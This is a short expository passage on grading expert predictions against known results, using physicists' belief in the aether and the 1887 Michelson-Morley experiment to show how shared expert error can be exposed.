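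A known result is better for grading predictions than recommendations, because a sensible experiment can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. But it can expose an error that every expert shares. If a test had compared physicists' predictions from 1880 with the results of the 1887 Michelson-Morley experiment, their belief in the aether would have counted against them, no matter how closely they agreed with each other.
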